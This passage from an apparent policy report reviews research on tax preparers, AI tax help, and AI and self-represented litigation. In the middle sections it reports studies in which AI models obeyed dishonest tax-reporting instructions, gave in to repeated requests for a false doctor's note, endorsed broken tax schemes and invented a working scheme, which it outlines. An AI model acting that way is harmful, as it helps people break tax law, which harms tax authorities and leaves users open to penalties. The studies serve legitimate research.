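Italian records show more clearly how clients and accountants find each other. *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) covers about 4.7 million people who ran their own businesses, 97% of whom used an accountant. Those whose accountant's other clients evaded a lot of tax tended to evade a lot themselves.

This is partly because people choose an accountant who suits them. When an accountant retired or closed their practice, clients tended to move to one whose other clients had a similar record of evasion. An honest accountant may therefore do little for overall compliance if clients who want to evade tax can find a more tolerant one nearby.

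But accountants also passed on information that made clients more careful. The researchers could see the data the revenue agency had used to choose whom to audit, so they could compare audited people with similar people who were not audited. Audited taxpayers reported 7.5% more income the next year. Unaudited clients of the same accountant reported 1.5% more. The effect on the audited person faded, while the effect on the other clients grew over three years. The average accountant had 31 clients, and the researchers calculate that the unaudited clients' combined increase was more than three times the audited person's.

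### Letters and visits to preparers

The IRS has tried to use preparers in the same way, contacting one person to correct many returns. Masken reports on randomized trials, before the 2013 and 2014 filing seasons, of preparers with many doubtful returns on Schedule C, the form for people who run their own businesses. Some preparers received a visit from an IRS agent and others a letter. Masken counted preparers as improved if the share of their Schedule C returns that a computer model flagged fell by at least five percentage points.

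Compared with control groups, visits increased the share of preparers who improved, by 12 percentage points in the first year and 13 in the second. A letter about checking clients' claims increased it by 7 and 9 points. But a visit cost over $100 and a letter under $1, so the IRS dropped the visits. Clients with doubtful returns were no more likely to leave preparers who improved. After visits, 22% of these clients left, compared with 26% in the control group. This suggests that the preparers had caused many of the errors, since clients who wanted to cheat would have had a reason to leave.

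The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers* describes a later trial, in which the IRS sent letters in December 2020 to preparers with likely errors on their clients' claims for the EITC and other credits. Among the 4,445 preparers whom the IRS had not recently contacted, the letters cut the share of returns with likely errors by 2.1 percentage points, from 31.9%. They had no clear effect on preparers who had already heard from the agency. A version redesigned using behavioral science worked no better than the old one.

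Total refunds fell by $36,351 per preparer, but credits with likely errors fell by only $13,104. The preparers may have taken on fewer clients, or some may have become too cautious and left out credits their clients were due.

Writing to the clients had a larger effect. In a trial covering 77,692 returns, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance Through Outreach to Clients of Return Preparers* found that a letter reduced likely errors by 7.3 percentage points and the average refund by $426. Among the same preparers' other clients, who got no letter, likely errors were also 3.2 points lower. Some recipients changed preparers or did their own returns, but the letter also raised the share who did not file at all by about 2.7 percentage points. Some of these people may have had no right to a refund, but others may have been frightened out of claiming money they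 were owed. Both trials used an IRS formula, rather than audits, to identify returns with likely errors.

### Questions, defaults and the refund total

Tax software has no client relationship to protect, but its design can still affect what people report. If the question "Did anyone pay you in cash?" appears on the screen, a waitress will think about her tips. If cash income is in a menu she has to open, she can skip it without lying. Defaults have a similar effect, since a blank box usually counts as zero.

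Many programs also show a running refund total. Suppose it falls from $2,100 to $1,500 when a user enters income from weekend work. She may feel that the entry has cost her $600, though she was never entitled to that money. If she deletes the entry, she will see the total return to $2,100. Two of the preparers GAO visited in 2014 showed the mechanic the same kind of comparison.

Research suggests that the design of an interface can affect how honestly people report. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, about 75% were. About half were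 honest when they chose the examples that trained the machine, and 12% to 16% were honest when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Tax software that asks for each fact resembles the explicit rules, because a user who wants to cheat has to type a false number. Telling an agent to "get me the biggest refund" is closer to using the dial. The dice players risked no audit or penalty, so real taxpayers would probably cheat less. But the gap between the two interfaces is large, which suggests a company could make its users more honest by having the agent ask them to confirm each figure.

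People may also misunderstand what a tool tells them. Cauble (2026) surveyed 2,191 US adults and found that they could interpret the IRS's informal guidance in ways that conflict with tax law. Their impressions often depended on whether it came from an automated tool or an IRS publication.

### Income that the IRS can already see

Employers send the IRS a copy of each worker's wage statement, a practice economists call third-party reporting. If a cashier earns $30,000 and reports $22,000, her return will not match her employer's figure, whether she had help from an accountant, a chatbot or no one. A house painter whose customers pay him $30,000 in cash can leave out $8,000 with much less risk of being caught.

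Battaglini and colleagues cite a Danish experiment by Kleven and others in which the tax agency sent people letters threatening audits. The letters had a significant effect on the income that people reported themselves, but none on income that someone else had already reported, probably because there was little left to correct.

The 2020 results from DeBacker and colleagues follow the same line:

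- **Wages.** Paid preparers had no measurable effect.
- **Partnerships, small corporations and rents.** Auditors added $12,823 more to the income of people who used a preparer.
- **Deductions.** Auditors disallowed $1,823 more in job expenses and $814 more in gifts to charity. For interest payments, which include the mortgage interest that lenders report to the IRS, there was no significant difference.

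The estimate for people who run a business alone was too imprecise to be useful. Auditors found unreported business income on 71% of their returns done by paid preparers and 74% of those they prepared themselves. Masken reports that errors in reporting this kind of income accounted for about $68 billion of unpaid tax in 2001, almost 30% of all unpaid individual income tax.

Wage earners usually have little room to overclaim because employers report their wages. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is an important exception, since a claim can depend on facts that nobody else reports, such as where a separated father's daughter lives. Such claims often contain errors, but DeBacker and colleagues found that preparers had no effect on the size of EITC corrections after accounting for differences between clients.

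### Whether an AI helper serves the refund or the law

A user might ask an AI model to leave out cash income, which could increase their refund but would break the law. The Max Planck researchers tested how agents respond to such requests with a tax evasion game, in which people could gain by misreporting their earnings. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report for them. When the instructions were fully dishonest, human agents followed them 26% of the time and an AI model followed them 61% of the time, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying.

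The researchers also tested safeguards, and the most effective was a sentence in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in that task. Someone who wants to cheat won't write that sentence, so the company that makes the tool would have to add it.

The models in those experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies between June and September 2026. In each conversation, the user made the same unreasonable demand four times, for example for a doctor's note to cover a sick day the user had not taken. More capable models gave in less often (correlation between −0.64 and −0.69), and the trend held within most companies as well as between them. None of the conversations was about tax, but a false doctor's note is fairly similar to a false expense claim.

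In the second set of conversations, Anthropic's models gave way 7% of the time, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. These averages include older models, and much of the difference came from one scene. Parikh also decided what counted as giving way, which included apologizing for a sensible warning. Still, if models differ this much, a business owner who gets a refusal from one chatbot can try another, as Italian taxpayers did with accountants, and switching chatbots takes a minute.

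Refusing an obvious lie is easier for a model than responding well to the designer with suitcases in her closet. She isn't asking for an obvious lie, and a model that tells her what she wants to hear may not look dishonest.

### Finding tax schemes

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known schemes for reducing US tax. It asked whether each scheme was "correct", meaning that it would hold up in court, and whether it was "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable legal basis. A reasonable basis may be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses the scheme. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and people who use them hope that the IRS won't look.

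The wording of the question greatly affected the answer. Without an expert's analysis to guide it, Claude Sonnet 4 called 35 of the 36 schemes viable but only 22 correct. So asking whether a deduction is "arguable" may get a yes even when asking whether it is "allowed" would get a no.

The researchers then changed one step in each scheme so that no expert would think it worked. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the broken schemes viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20, and Meta's much weaker Llama 3.3 accepted 31. When asked whether the broken schemes were correct, the first three models rejected all of them, but only because the researchers had rewritten the schemes until they did. The models tended to assume facts that would make a scheme succeed. A client might welcome such advice and then have the scheme rejected in an audit.

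Models could also invent tax schemes. Given a goal and the relevant law, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. In it, an investment fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first, while the taxpayer owns most of the fund and can deduct most of the loss. Other investors then put in more money, so most of the later gain goes to them.

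These models are also out of date, and newer ones are probably better at this. Tax lawyers who design such schemes often charge over $1,000 an hour, so their customers are mostly companies and wealthy people. Cheap AI could bring similar advice to a dentist or a landlord. It could also help the IRS find a scheme and shut it down before many people use it. For that reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with the agency's researchers and published only five.

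### What the tax record predicts for AI

Games and test conversations cannot show what people with AI put on real tax returns. Some researchers have run field experiments, and *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper about taxing people who delegate to AI agents, cites one on property tax appeals. But openly asking the government for a lower bill is different from leaving out cash income and hoping nobody notices. For income tax returns, the record of tax preparers is still a useful guide.

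For wage earners, it predicts little change in reported income. AI would have more effect on the credits they claim, where it could raise or lower compliance. An agent that asks where each child lived would prevent some of the mistakes that preparers make. But once it explains the residency test to the separated father, he also knows which answer would qualify him for the credit.

Judging by the record, AI help would probably lead people with business income to underreport more, particularly if companies compete to offer the largest refund. The owners with the most income would gain the most, as they have from accountants and lawyers. The results for volunteers suggest that a tool might not have this effect if its maker earns nothing from the refund. A preparer can be fined $5,000 for knowingly breaking a rule. If an AI company faces no similar penalty, only the model's training and the company's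 concern for its reputation would keep the tool from helping people underreport.

The IRS could visit very few of the roughly 700,000 preparers registered at the time of Masken's trials. If most business owners came to use one of a handful of AI tools, the agency could raise a doubtful deduction directly with each tool's maker. These companies would also learn from their users which claims the IRS questions and which it lets through. Italian accountants with 31 clients apiece used this kind of information to make their clients more careful. An AI company with millions of users could do the same, or it could tell them where it is safe to claim more.

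## Who uses AI for taxes, benefits and money

In the 2026 tax season, 39% of workers with income from tips or overtime used AI on their returns, compared with 9% of other filers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026). Similarly, EITC claimants took up electronic filing well before higher earners did. Both groups had a particular reason to want help with that year's return. In general, though, people with higher incomes are much more likely to use chatbots, and surveys of tax filers leave out the people who might gain most.

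### Who uses chatbots at all

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, and use rose steeply with income.

| Group | Use chatbots | Have heard nothing about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% |
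| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 7% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 11% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 30% |

Assuming that people who have never heard of chatbots don't use them, about a third of lower-income non-users (20 ÷ 59) have never heard of them, compared with about an eighth of upper-income non-users (4 ÷ 34). An advertisement or a librarian might introduce some of these people to chatbots. The other non-users know that chatbots exist but don't use them.

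Race makes less difference than income, except that use is higher among Asian adults. Use was 46% among White adults, 49% among Black and Hispanic adults, and 70% among Asian adults, but Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Pew's tables do not break down use by disability.

The clearest figures on how AI use varies by education cover use at work. One in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to do so as those with a high school diploma. Some of that gap probably reflects their jobs, since a consultant has more documents to draft than a roofer. The gap in private use may therefore be smaller.

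The figures also depend on the question. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 US citizens, only 31% said they never used AI tools, 6% were not sure, and the other 63% used them. "AI tools" covers more than chatbots, and YouGov's volunteers answer surveys online, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people who don't use chatbots still read AI-written text.

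In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster, and their lead grew over the period. The data exclude phones, which may matter more to households without a computer.

A gap that widens early on can still shrink later. Suppose poorer households take up AI exactly as richer ones do, but a year later. If use among richer households goes from 5% to 20%, 45%, 65% and 75% over five years, the gap goes from 5 points to 15, 25, 20 and 10. The gap in the Pew survey was 25 points, but one survey can't show whether it has peaked.

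In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By 2026 that gap had almost disappeared, but men were still more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%) and about twice as likely to use AI for taxes.

### The 2026 tax season

Survey estimates of AI use for taxes in 2026 ranged from 11% to 37%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. The software company Qlik commissioned a survey of 2,001 people in late February. Among those required to file, 11% had used AI for tax help or planned to, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users*. The figure was 14% for men and 7% for women (Business Wire, 2026).

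A poll of workers by the software company Adobe (2026) found a much higher figure, 26%, up from 11% a year earlier. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026) described this 26% as "now using" AI to file, while Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, said they planned to use it, which is a weaker claim. Both Qlik and Adobe sell software that can help people work with data or documents, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

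The highest figure comes from a survey for Invoice Home, which makes invoicing software. Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents would consider trusting AI over hiring a tax professional, down from 43% in 2025. Bramwell (2026), in *Most Taxpayers Trust Tax Pros Over AI for Tax Preparation, Survey Finds*, takes this as a sign that most Americans don't trust AI with their taxes, but people who prefer an accountant can still ask a chatbot about a deduction.

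| Survey | Whom it covered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 1,200 people who had filed by late March | Used AI in preparing the return | 19% |
| Qlik | People required to file | Used or plan to use AI for tax help | 11% |
| Adobe | Workers | Plan to use AI to help file | 26% |
| Invoice Home | Tax filers | Would consider AI over a professional | 37% |

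The Bipartisan Policy Center's figure is the best measure of actual use because it comes from people who had already filed their returns. It may not hold for people who filed in April, who often have more complicated returns or owe money. Of the filers surveyed, 19% used AI, 11% for the first time and 8% as repeat users. Use among these filers therefore more than doubled in a year, unless many earlier users had stopped. OpenAI reported that tax queries on ChatGPT had quadrupled, according to GovTech's *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes* (2026), but that counts queries rather than people, and one filer can send dozens.

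Most people used AI for advice. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll, the most common use was asking how the tax rules work (20% of all filers), followed by choosing deductions and looking for mistakes in the return (18% each). The 20% figure is higher than the 19% who had used AI because the question also covered people who only planned to use it. About 30% of the tax queries on ChatGPT were requests for help with forms and tax software.

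This suggests that many AI users kept their software or accountant and added a chatbot for a second opinion. The chatbot doesn't save them any fees, so they gain only if it finds a deduction or catches a mistake.

Younger filers are much more likely to use AI than older ones. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll, 30% of filers under 45 used AI, compared with 15% of those aged 45 to 54 and 6% of those 55 and older. About half of the oldest group said they would never use it to file.

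### Why tipped and overtime workers went first

Workers who earned tips or overtime pay made up a third of filers in the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll but about two-thirds of AI users. A federal law passed in 2025 created new deductions for both kinds of income, so these workers had unfamiliar rules to understand and could lower their taxes by applying them correctly.

They are also young, which explains part of their lead. Three-quarters of them were under 45, compared with 35% of other filers. Suppose that only age mattered, and take the figures for older filers that would make the gap as wide as possible:

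tips or overtime: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 15% = 26%

other filers: 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 6% = 14%

Judging by these broad age bands, age explains at most about 12 points of the 30-point gap. The new deductions are the most likely explanation for much of the rest, though people in these jobs may differ in other ways.

Tipped and overtime workers were less likely than other filers to have a college degree (37% against 46%), yet they were four times as likely to use AI. An immediate reason to use it seems to have mattered more than education, which is evidence against a simple version of the head-start argument.

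But they are only a rough stand-in for people with low incomes. A nurse or a police officer can earn a lot from overtime. A deduction is also worth less to people who owe little tax. A $5,000 deduction saves $600 for a worker taxed at 12%, but nothing for one who owes no income tax. The EITC, by contrast, can pay money even to people who owe no income tax. Both benefits may lead low earners to seek help, but the poorest workers gain much more from the EITC.

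### Benefits, banking and dealing with government

There is less survey evidence on benefits than on taxes. Neither the Pew nor the YouGov survey asked about using AI to apply for benefits. OpenAI's published categories don't help much either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that the "Seeking Information" category includes both legal clarifications and celebrity trivia.

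*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14.65 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search by topic. Schmitz and colleagues cite it for an estimate that about 1% of requests to Gemini concern dealing with government.

One percent is a lot for something people do so rarely. Iscenko and colleagues, who work for Google, compared US conversations outside work with a national survey of how Americans spend their time. Government services and civic duties took up almost 20 times as large a share of conversations as of time. If the share of conversations is about 1%, the share of time is about

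1% ÷ 20 = 0.05%

which is about 22 seconds in a day with 12 waking hours outside work. So the ratio is high partly because people spend so little time dealing with government. It also doesn't mean that 1% of users asked such questions, since someone may ask about a parking fine once and about homework every day.

Getting licenses and paying taxes, fines or fees made up the largest part of this category. Civic duties such as voting and jury service came next, followed by questions about social services. The records cover April 6 to 19, which includes the US tax deadline, so taxes would probably make up a smaller share at other times of year.

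Just under half of these conversations took place outside weekday office hours. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that AI in effect keeps government offices open around the clock. That helps people who can't call the benefits office from work. But someone awake 16 hours a day has 72 waking hours a week outside office hours and only 40 within them, so people ask nearly twice as often per waking hour when offices are open. Many may be using AI while they deal with an office, or because they can't get through to one.

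Google now advertises Gemini for this purpose. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026) uses the study's findings to recommend Gemini for renewing a driver's license and paying taxes.

Of the 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues attribute to AI, nine concerned benefits and social protection, while 19 concerned courts and legal services. They also list Brazil's temporary disability benefit, where claims have become more complex. This is one of the few signs of AI use in claims by people who are ill or disabled, though the person writing may be a relative or a paid helper. The researchers chose cases in which someone had publicly blamed AI, and officials may notice a long legal argument more easily than a well-completed benefits form.

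Financial advice is a more common use of AI, at least as an intention. In the Invoice Home survey, 24% planned to rely on ChatGPT for financial advice in 2026, about as many as planned to hire a financial adviser for the first time (22%). People are warier of AI giving legal advice. In the YouGov survey, 39% thought AI tools should be allowed to offer advice on investments and finance, and 34% thought they should not. Only 27% supported allowing them to offer personalized legal advice, and 45% opposed it.

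Language may be less of a barrier with AI than with older tools. Only about a third of the conversations worldwide in Google's records were in English, and people used much the same mix of languages for work as for private matters. A Spanish speaker can type a question to Gemini, while the Spanish version of the IRS chatbot had no box for typing one. But the records do not show whether answers about US benefits are as good in Spanish as in English.

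### Free tools and paid ones

Price is no longer much of an obstacle to asking AI a question. Google's AI search has more than a billion monthly users, and the Gemini app had over 900 million in May 2026. Both are free to use, but AI companies generally limit how much free users can use the strongest models and agents that work for a long time.

The best model in the corporate tax test cost $13 per answer, so a company that gives its chatbot away or charges a small monthly fee can't afford to provide many such answers. The much cheaper model in that test left out essential points more often, and an answer that omits a condition can cause a family to lose a tax credit.

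People with higher pay also use AI more, at least at work. Across US occupations, 1% higher median pay goes with about 2.7% more Gemini conversations per worker. The median job pays $62,252 when jobs are weighted by number of workers, $82,919 when weighted by conversations, and $86,157 when weighted by amount of text, so people in better-paid jobs seem to have longer conversations as well as more of them. They may get more practice with AI, which could help them with their own taxes.

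There is little evidence on whether this practice improves the results of tax or benefit claims. Anthropic's market experiment found that a stronger model got better prices, while the medical study by Bean and colleagues found that people got much worse results with a model than the model got alone. Both findings are relevant to tax questions, because a better model can draw on more rules but still needs the right facts. Good results with careful users also may not carry over to everyone else. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an improved version of a Claude agent that ran a vending business. It did much better in Anthropic's own offices but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console.

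Agents may also have different early users from chatbots. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's AI browser, which can act on websites for its user. They found large differences between groups in adoption and amount of use. Surveys that ask only about "AI" or "chatbots" can't show whether the people with the most to claim are the ones who have an agent to complete a claim for them.

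### Whether users ended up with more money

Taxpayers are poor judges of whether AI helped them. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll, 89% of all filers were at least somewhat confident that their return was correct, although IRS audits have found errors that changed the tax or refund on at least half of returns. CBS News mentions a user of the social network X who said that Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, had helped raise a refund by $1,400. The increase might come from a deduction the user would otherwise have missed, or from a mistake that the IRS will later reverse.

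Google's figures don't show whether users benefited either, because, as Iscenko and colleagues point out, a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user achieved anything. They value the time AI might save US households at $14.9 billion to $149 billion a year, but they assumed that it would save 0.5% to 5% of the time spent on chores such as cooking, shopping and housework. They did not measure the time saved or any money that users received.

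Blank and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect. They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to work out how much of it a chatbot could replace, then compared how browsing changed in households with more and less replaceable browsing. They chose this method because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, which could bias a direct comparison. The method works only if browsing in these households would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT.

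They found that adopting ChatGPT increased the time people spent on leisure websites but left the time they spent on useful tasks, such as education and job searches, unchanged. They read this as a sign that people got more done in the same time. With a model of how households divide their time, they estimate that useful online tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. At that rate, an hour's task would take between

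60 ÷ 2.76 = 22 minutes and 60 ÷ 1.76 = 34 minutes

A saving this large would greatly reduce learning costs if it applied to claiming benefits. But the researchers saw only which sites people visited, not whether they finished anything. Leisure browsing also rose to an estimated four and a half times its previous level, roughly, which makes it hard to dismiss other explanations, such as a general shift in these households' habits. The users were ordinary households rather than professionals, and the study did not measure money received.

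The results could differ when a professional uses the AI on someone's behalf. Suppose a legal aid lawyer spends 30 hours a week drafting appeals against refused benefits, and AI cuts the time for each from three hours to two. She can then write 15 a week instead of 10. If she takes on five more clients, they may be people with good claims who wouldn't otherwise have appealed, and they would have an expert to check the work. If her office cuts her hours instead, the clients gain nothing. The same applies to a caseworker who processes applications faster, or a clinic that writes insurance appeals for its patients. A trial that measures only the time staff save can't show whether more patients or claimants were paid.

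A better trial would offer AI help to a randomly chosen half of a group of people with possible claims and follow everyone for two or three years. It would measure how much money each person received, minus fees, repayments and penalties. It would also include people who ignored the offer, because leaving them out would make the help look more useful than it was.

### What the use figures mean for the two arguments

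Upper-income adults are 1.6 times as likely to use chatbots as lower-income adults, and people in better-paid jobs use AI more at work. Both findings support the head-start argument. The evidence on taxes supports it less, because the workers with a new deduction to claim were ahead in using AI.

The levelling argument needs some lower-income users to be new entrants, but perhaps not many. Suppose that 10% of upper-income users drop an accountant and save $350 each, as in the earlier example. Averaged over all upper-income adults, including those who don't use AI, the gain is

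0.66 × 0.10 × $350 = $23

Suppose that a share *q* of lower-income users claim an EITC they would have missed, worth $861 on average, the same as the average credit among non-filers who claimed after receiving an IRS letter. Averaged over all lower-income adults, the gain is 0.41 × *q* × $861, which reaches $23 when *q* is about 6.5%. So if more than about one in 15 lower-income users were new claimants, lower-income adults would gain more on average, despite using AI less. The example ignores mistakes, which would raise the required share.

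The tax surveys can't show whether the real share is above or below that line. The Bipartisan Policy Center polled people who had filed, and Qlik's 11% covers people who were required to file. The levelling argument is about people like a mother who earns too little to have to file but could claim the EITC if she did. Qlik's figure would leave her out, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's would too if she hadn't filed.

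### The people AI tools miss

Most people who don't use chatbots have reasons that a free subscription would not change. In the Pew survey, 60% of non-users said lack of interest was a major reason, and many were concerned about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said a major reason was that they didn't know how to use a chatbot. Cost was not among the five reasons Pew asked about. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Some of them may still benefit through someone else, such as a daughter who uses a chatbot to help her father with a pension form.

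Others have access to an AI tool but lack the documents they need to file or apply. One in three people in Adobe's poll struggled to gather their tax documents. A chatbot can list what a claim needs, but it can't pick up a replacement Social Security card or persuade a school to write a letter.

A weak internet connection may be less of a problem for people using a chatbot than for people using an ordinary website. Iscenko and colleagues cite research from Sierra Leone in which web search results could use up to 3,000 times as much data as a text answer from an AI. But someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot may still have to load a long government form and upload photographs of her documents.

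Distrust affects how well AI can help people, as well as whether they use it. MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist* reports that 40% of people in the Qlik survey said they would never enter personal or financial information into an AI tool, including 50% of women and 29% of men. A chatbot can explain the EITC to a mother who won't share her income or where her children live, but it can't reliably tell her whether she qualifies.

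Some people may trust a chatbot more than an official. Of the people in Adobe's poll who expected to use AI, 83% planned to ask it embarrassing questions they were too nervous to ask a human adviser. A man who has not filed a tax return for six years might find it easier to admit this to a chatbot than to the IRS. That would make it less frightening to find out what to do, although he would still have to send the returns to the IRS.

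People who do not know they have a claim are the hardest to reach. An agent could look for claims without being asked, but the person would first have to give it information that two in five people say they would never share.

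## Who uses AI to go to court, and how their cases end

Court records are more useful here than surveys, because they list who had a lawyer and how each finished case ended. Surveys do not show whether people who used AI for taxes or benefits ended up with more money. In US federal courts, people suing without a lawyer started twice as many cases in fiscal year 2025 as in an average year before ChatGPT. They still almost never won a judgment, but the number who settled quickly more than doubled.

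### More people suing without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They excluded mass claims over things such as faulty products, as well as prisoners' cases, which follow different rules. The self-represented share of cases stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose from 11.4% in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

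Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, the people who start lawsuits.

| Who had no lawyer | Cases a year, 2015–2022 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff only | 19,705 | 39,167 |
| Defendant only | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Both sides | 775 | 1,081 |

One would expect this if easier drafting brings new people to court, since only a plaintiff decides whether there will be a lawsuit. Defendants may also use AI, as when a tenant sued by his landlord has a chatbot write his answer, but their cases would exist without it.

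The increase has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives Shah and Levy's count for 2026 as 29,323 self-represented cases by May, compared with 41,490 in the whole of 2025. (That total also draws on a second set of court records, so it differs slightly from the sum of the table.)

Self-representation grew mostly in simple types of cases. Shah and Levy divided 86 case types into two groups by how often people represented themselves before AI. The simple group includes civil rights, where the self-represented share was 51%, foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes patents (3%) and product liability (4%), and the self-represented share in this group barely changed after 2022. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for the types that make up 63% of the simple cases, and for none of the complex ones. A complaint is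 the document that starts a lawsuit, and writing it is a large part of the work in a simple case.

In *The New Pro Se*, the legal scholar Or Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases, by contrast, fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. These cases are mostly appeals by people who were denied disability benefits. In their conclusion, Shah and Levy list benefit appeals among the largest increases, which is hard to reconcile with Cohen-Sasson's result or with their own finding that complex cases, including these appeals, hardly changed.

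State and local courts hear over 90% of US civil cases, usually with simpler rules and lower fees than federal courts, so Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger there.

### When a person does without a lawyer

Shah and Levy adapt an economic model of people who can either buy a service or do the work at home. In it, a lawyer is worth

expected result with a lawyer − expected result without one + the cost of doing the work oneself

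and a person who sues hires a lawyer if this is at least as much as the fee. Suppose a woman expects $12,000 with a lawyer and $9,000 without, and that doing the work herself would cost her $3,000 in time and worry. The lawyer is worth $3,000 + $3,000 = $6,000 to her, so she pays a $5,000 fee. If AI cuts her own work to $1,000, the lawyer is worth only $4,000, and she represents herself. She is a switcher.

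Shah and Levy's formula for the rise in self-representation covers only switchers like her, because it assumes a fixed group of people who sue. The model has a separate condition for new entrants, who sue only if suing is better than doing nothing.

The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat, so most of the additional cases look like new entrants. By Cohen-Sasson's count, self-represented plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, while represented filings fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if everyone missing from the second group had switched, they would account for

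(31,654 − 30,637) ÷ (6,423 − 4,152) = 45%

of the increase. The true share could be higher only if other people brought new cases with lawyers and so hid some of the switching. It could easily be lower, since in one of the largest categories the fall in represented cases had begun before ChatGPT.

A new entrant who loses has spent the filing fee and her time, but a switcher may lose a case that a lawyer would have won.

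### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got ChatGPT at the same time, so they have no group without it and can only compare recent years with the past. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in their highest year before AI, which rules out a local cause, such as a new policy in one courthouse, but not a national one.

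Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes two national causes. The first is debt. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Those lawsuits should increase the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. Debt could still explain some of the rise, because hardship may also lead people to sue a lender or an employer.

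The second possible cause is that federal agencies have cut back on suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new cases. This explanation fits better than the first because it would lead more people to sue, and in the kinds of case where the increase occurred. However, the self-represented share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

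The Great Recession offers a rough comparison because it came before AI chatbots. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that self-represented federal filings rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, far less than the recent increase. The Georgetown reply puts the rise from 2008 to 2012 at 42%, which would make the recession a much closer precedent, but Shah and Levy describe the self-represented share as stable through those years.

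AI therefore seems likely to account for much of the increase, though nobody has measured how much.

### How many complaints AI helped to write

Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The Georgetown reply describes these as complaints by self-represented people, but the sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably has too few self-represented plaintiffs.

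The reply also objects that detectors can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language. A single false alarm in 800 old complaints is good evidence that false alarms were rare in the sample, but it is weaker evidence about self-represented immigrants, because lawyers wrote most of the text Pangram checked.

In November 2026, Stanford researchers examined the problem of detecting AI writing in the first study of its use in state trial courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives detectors less evidence to use. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. A detection rate for court papers therefore means little unless someone has tested the detector on court papers.

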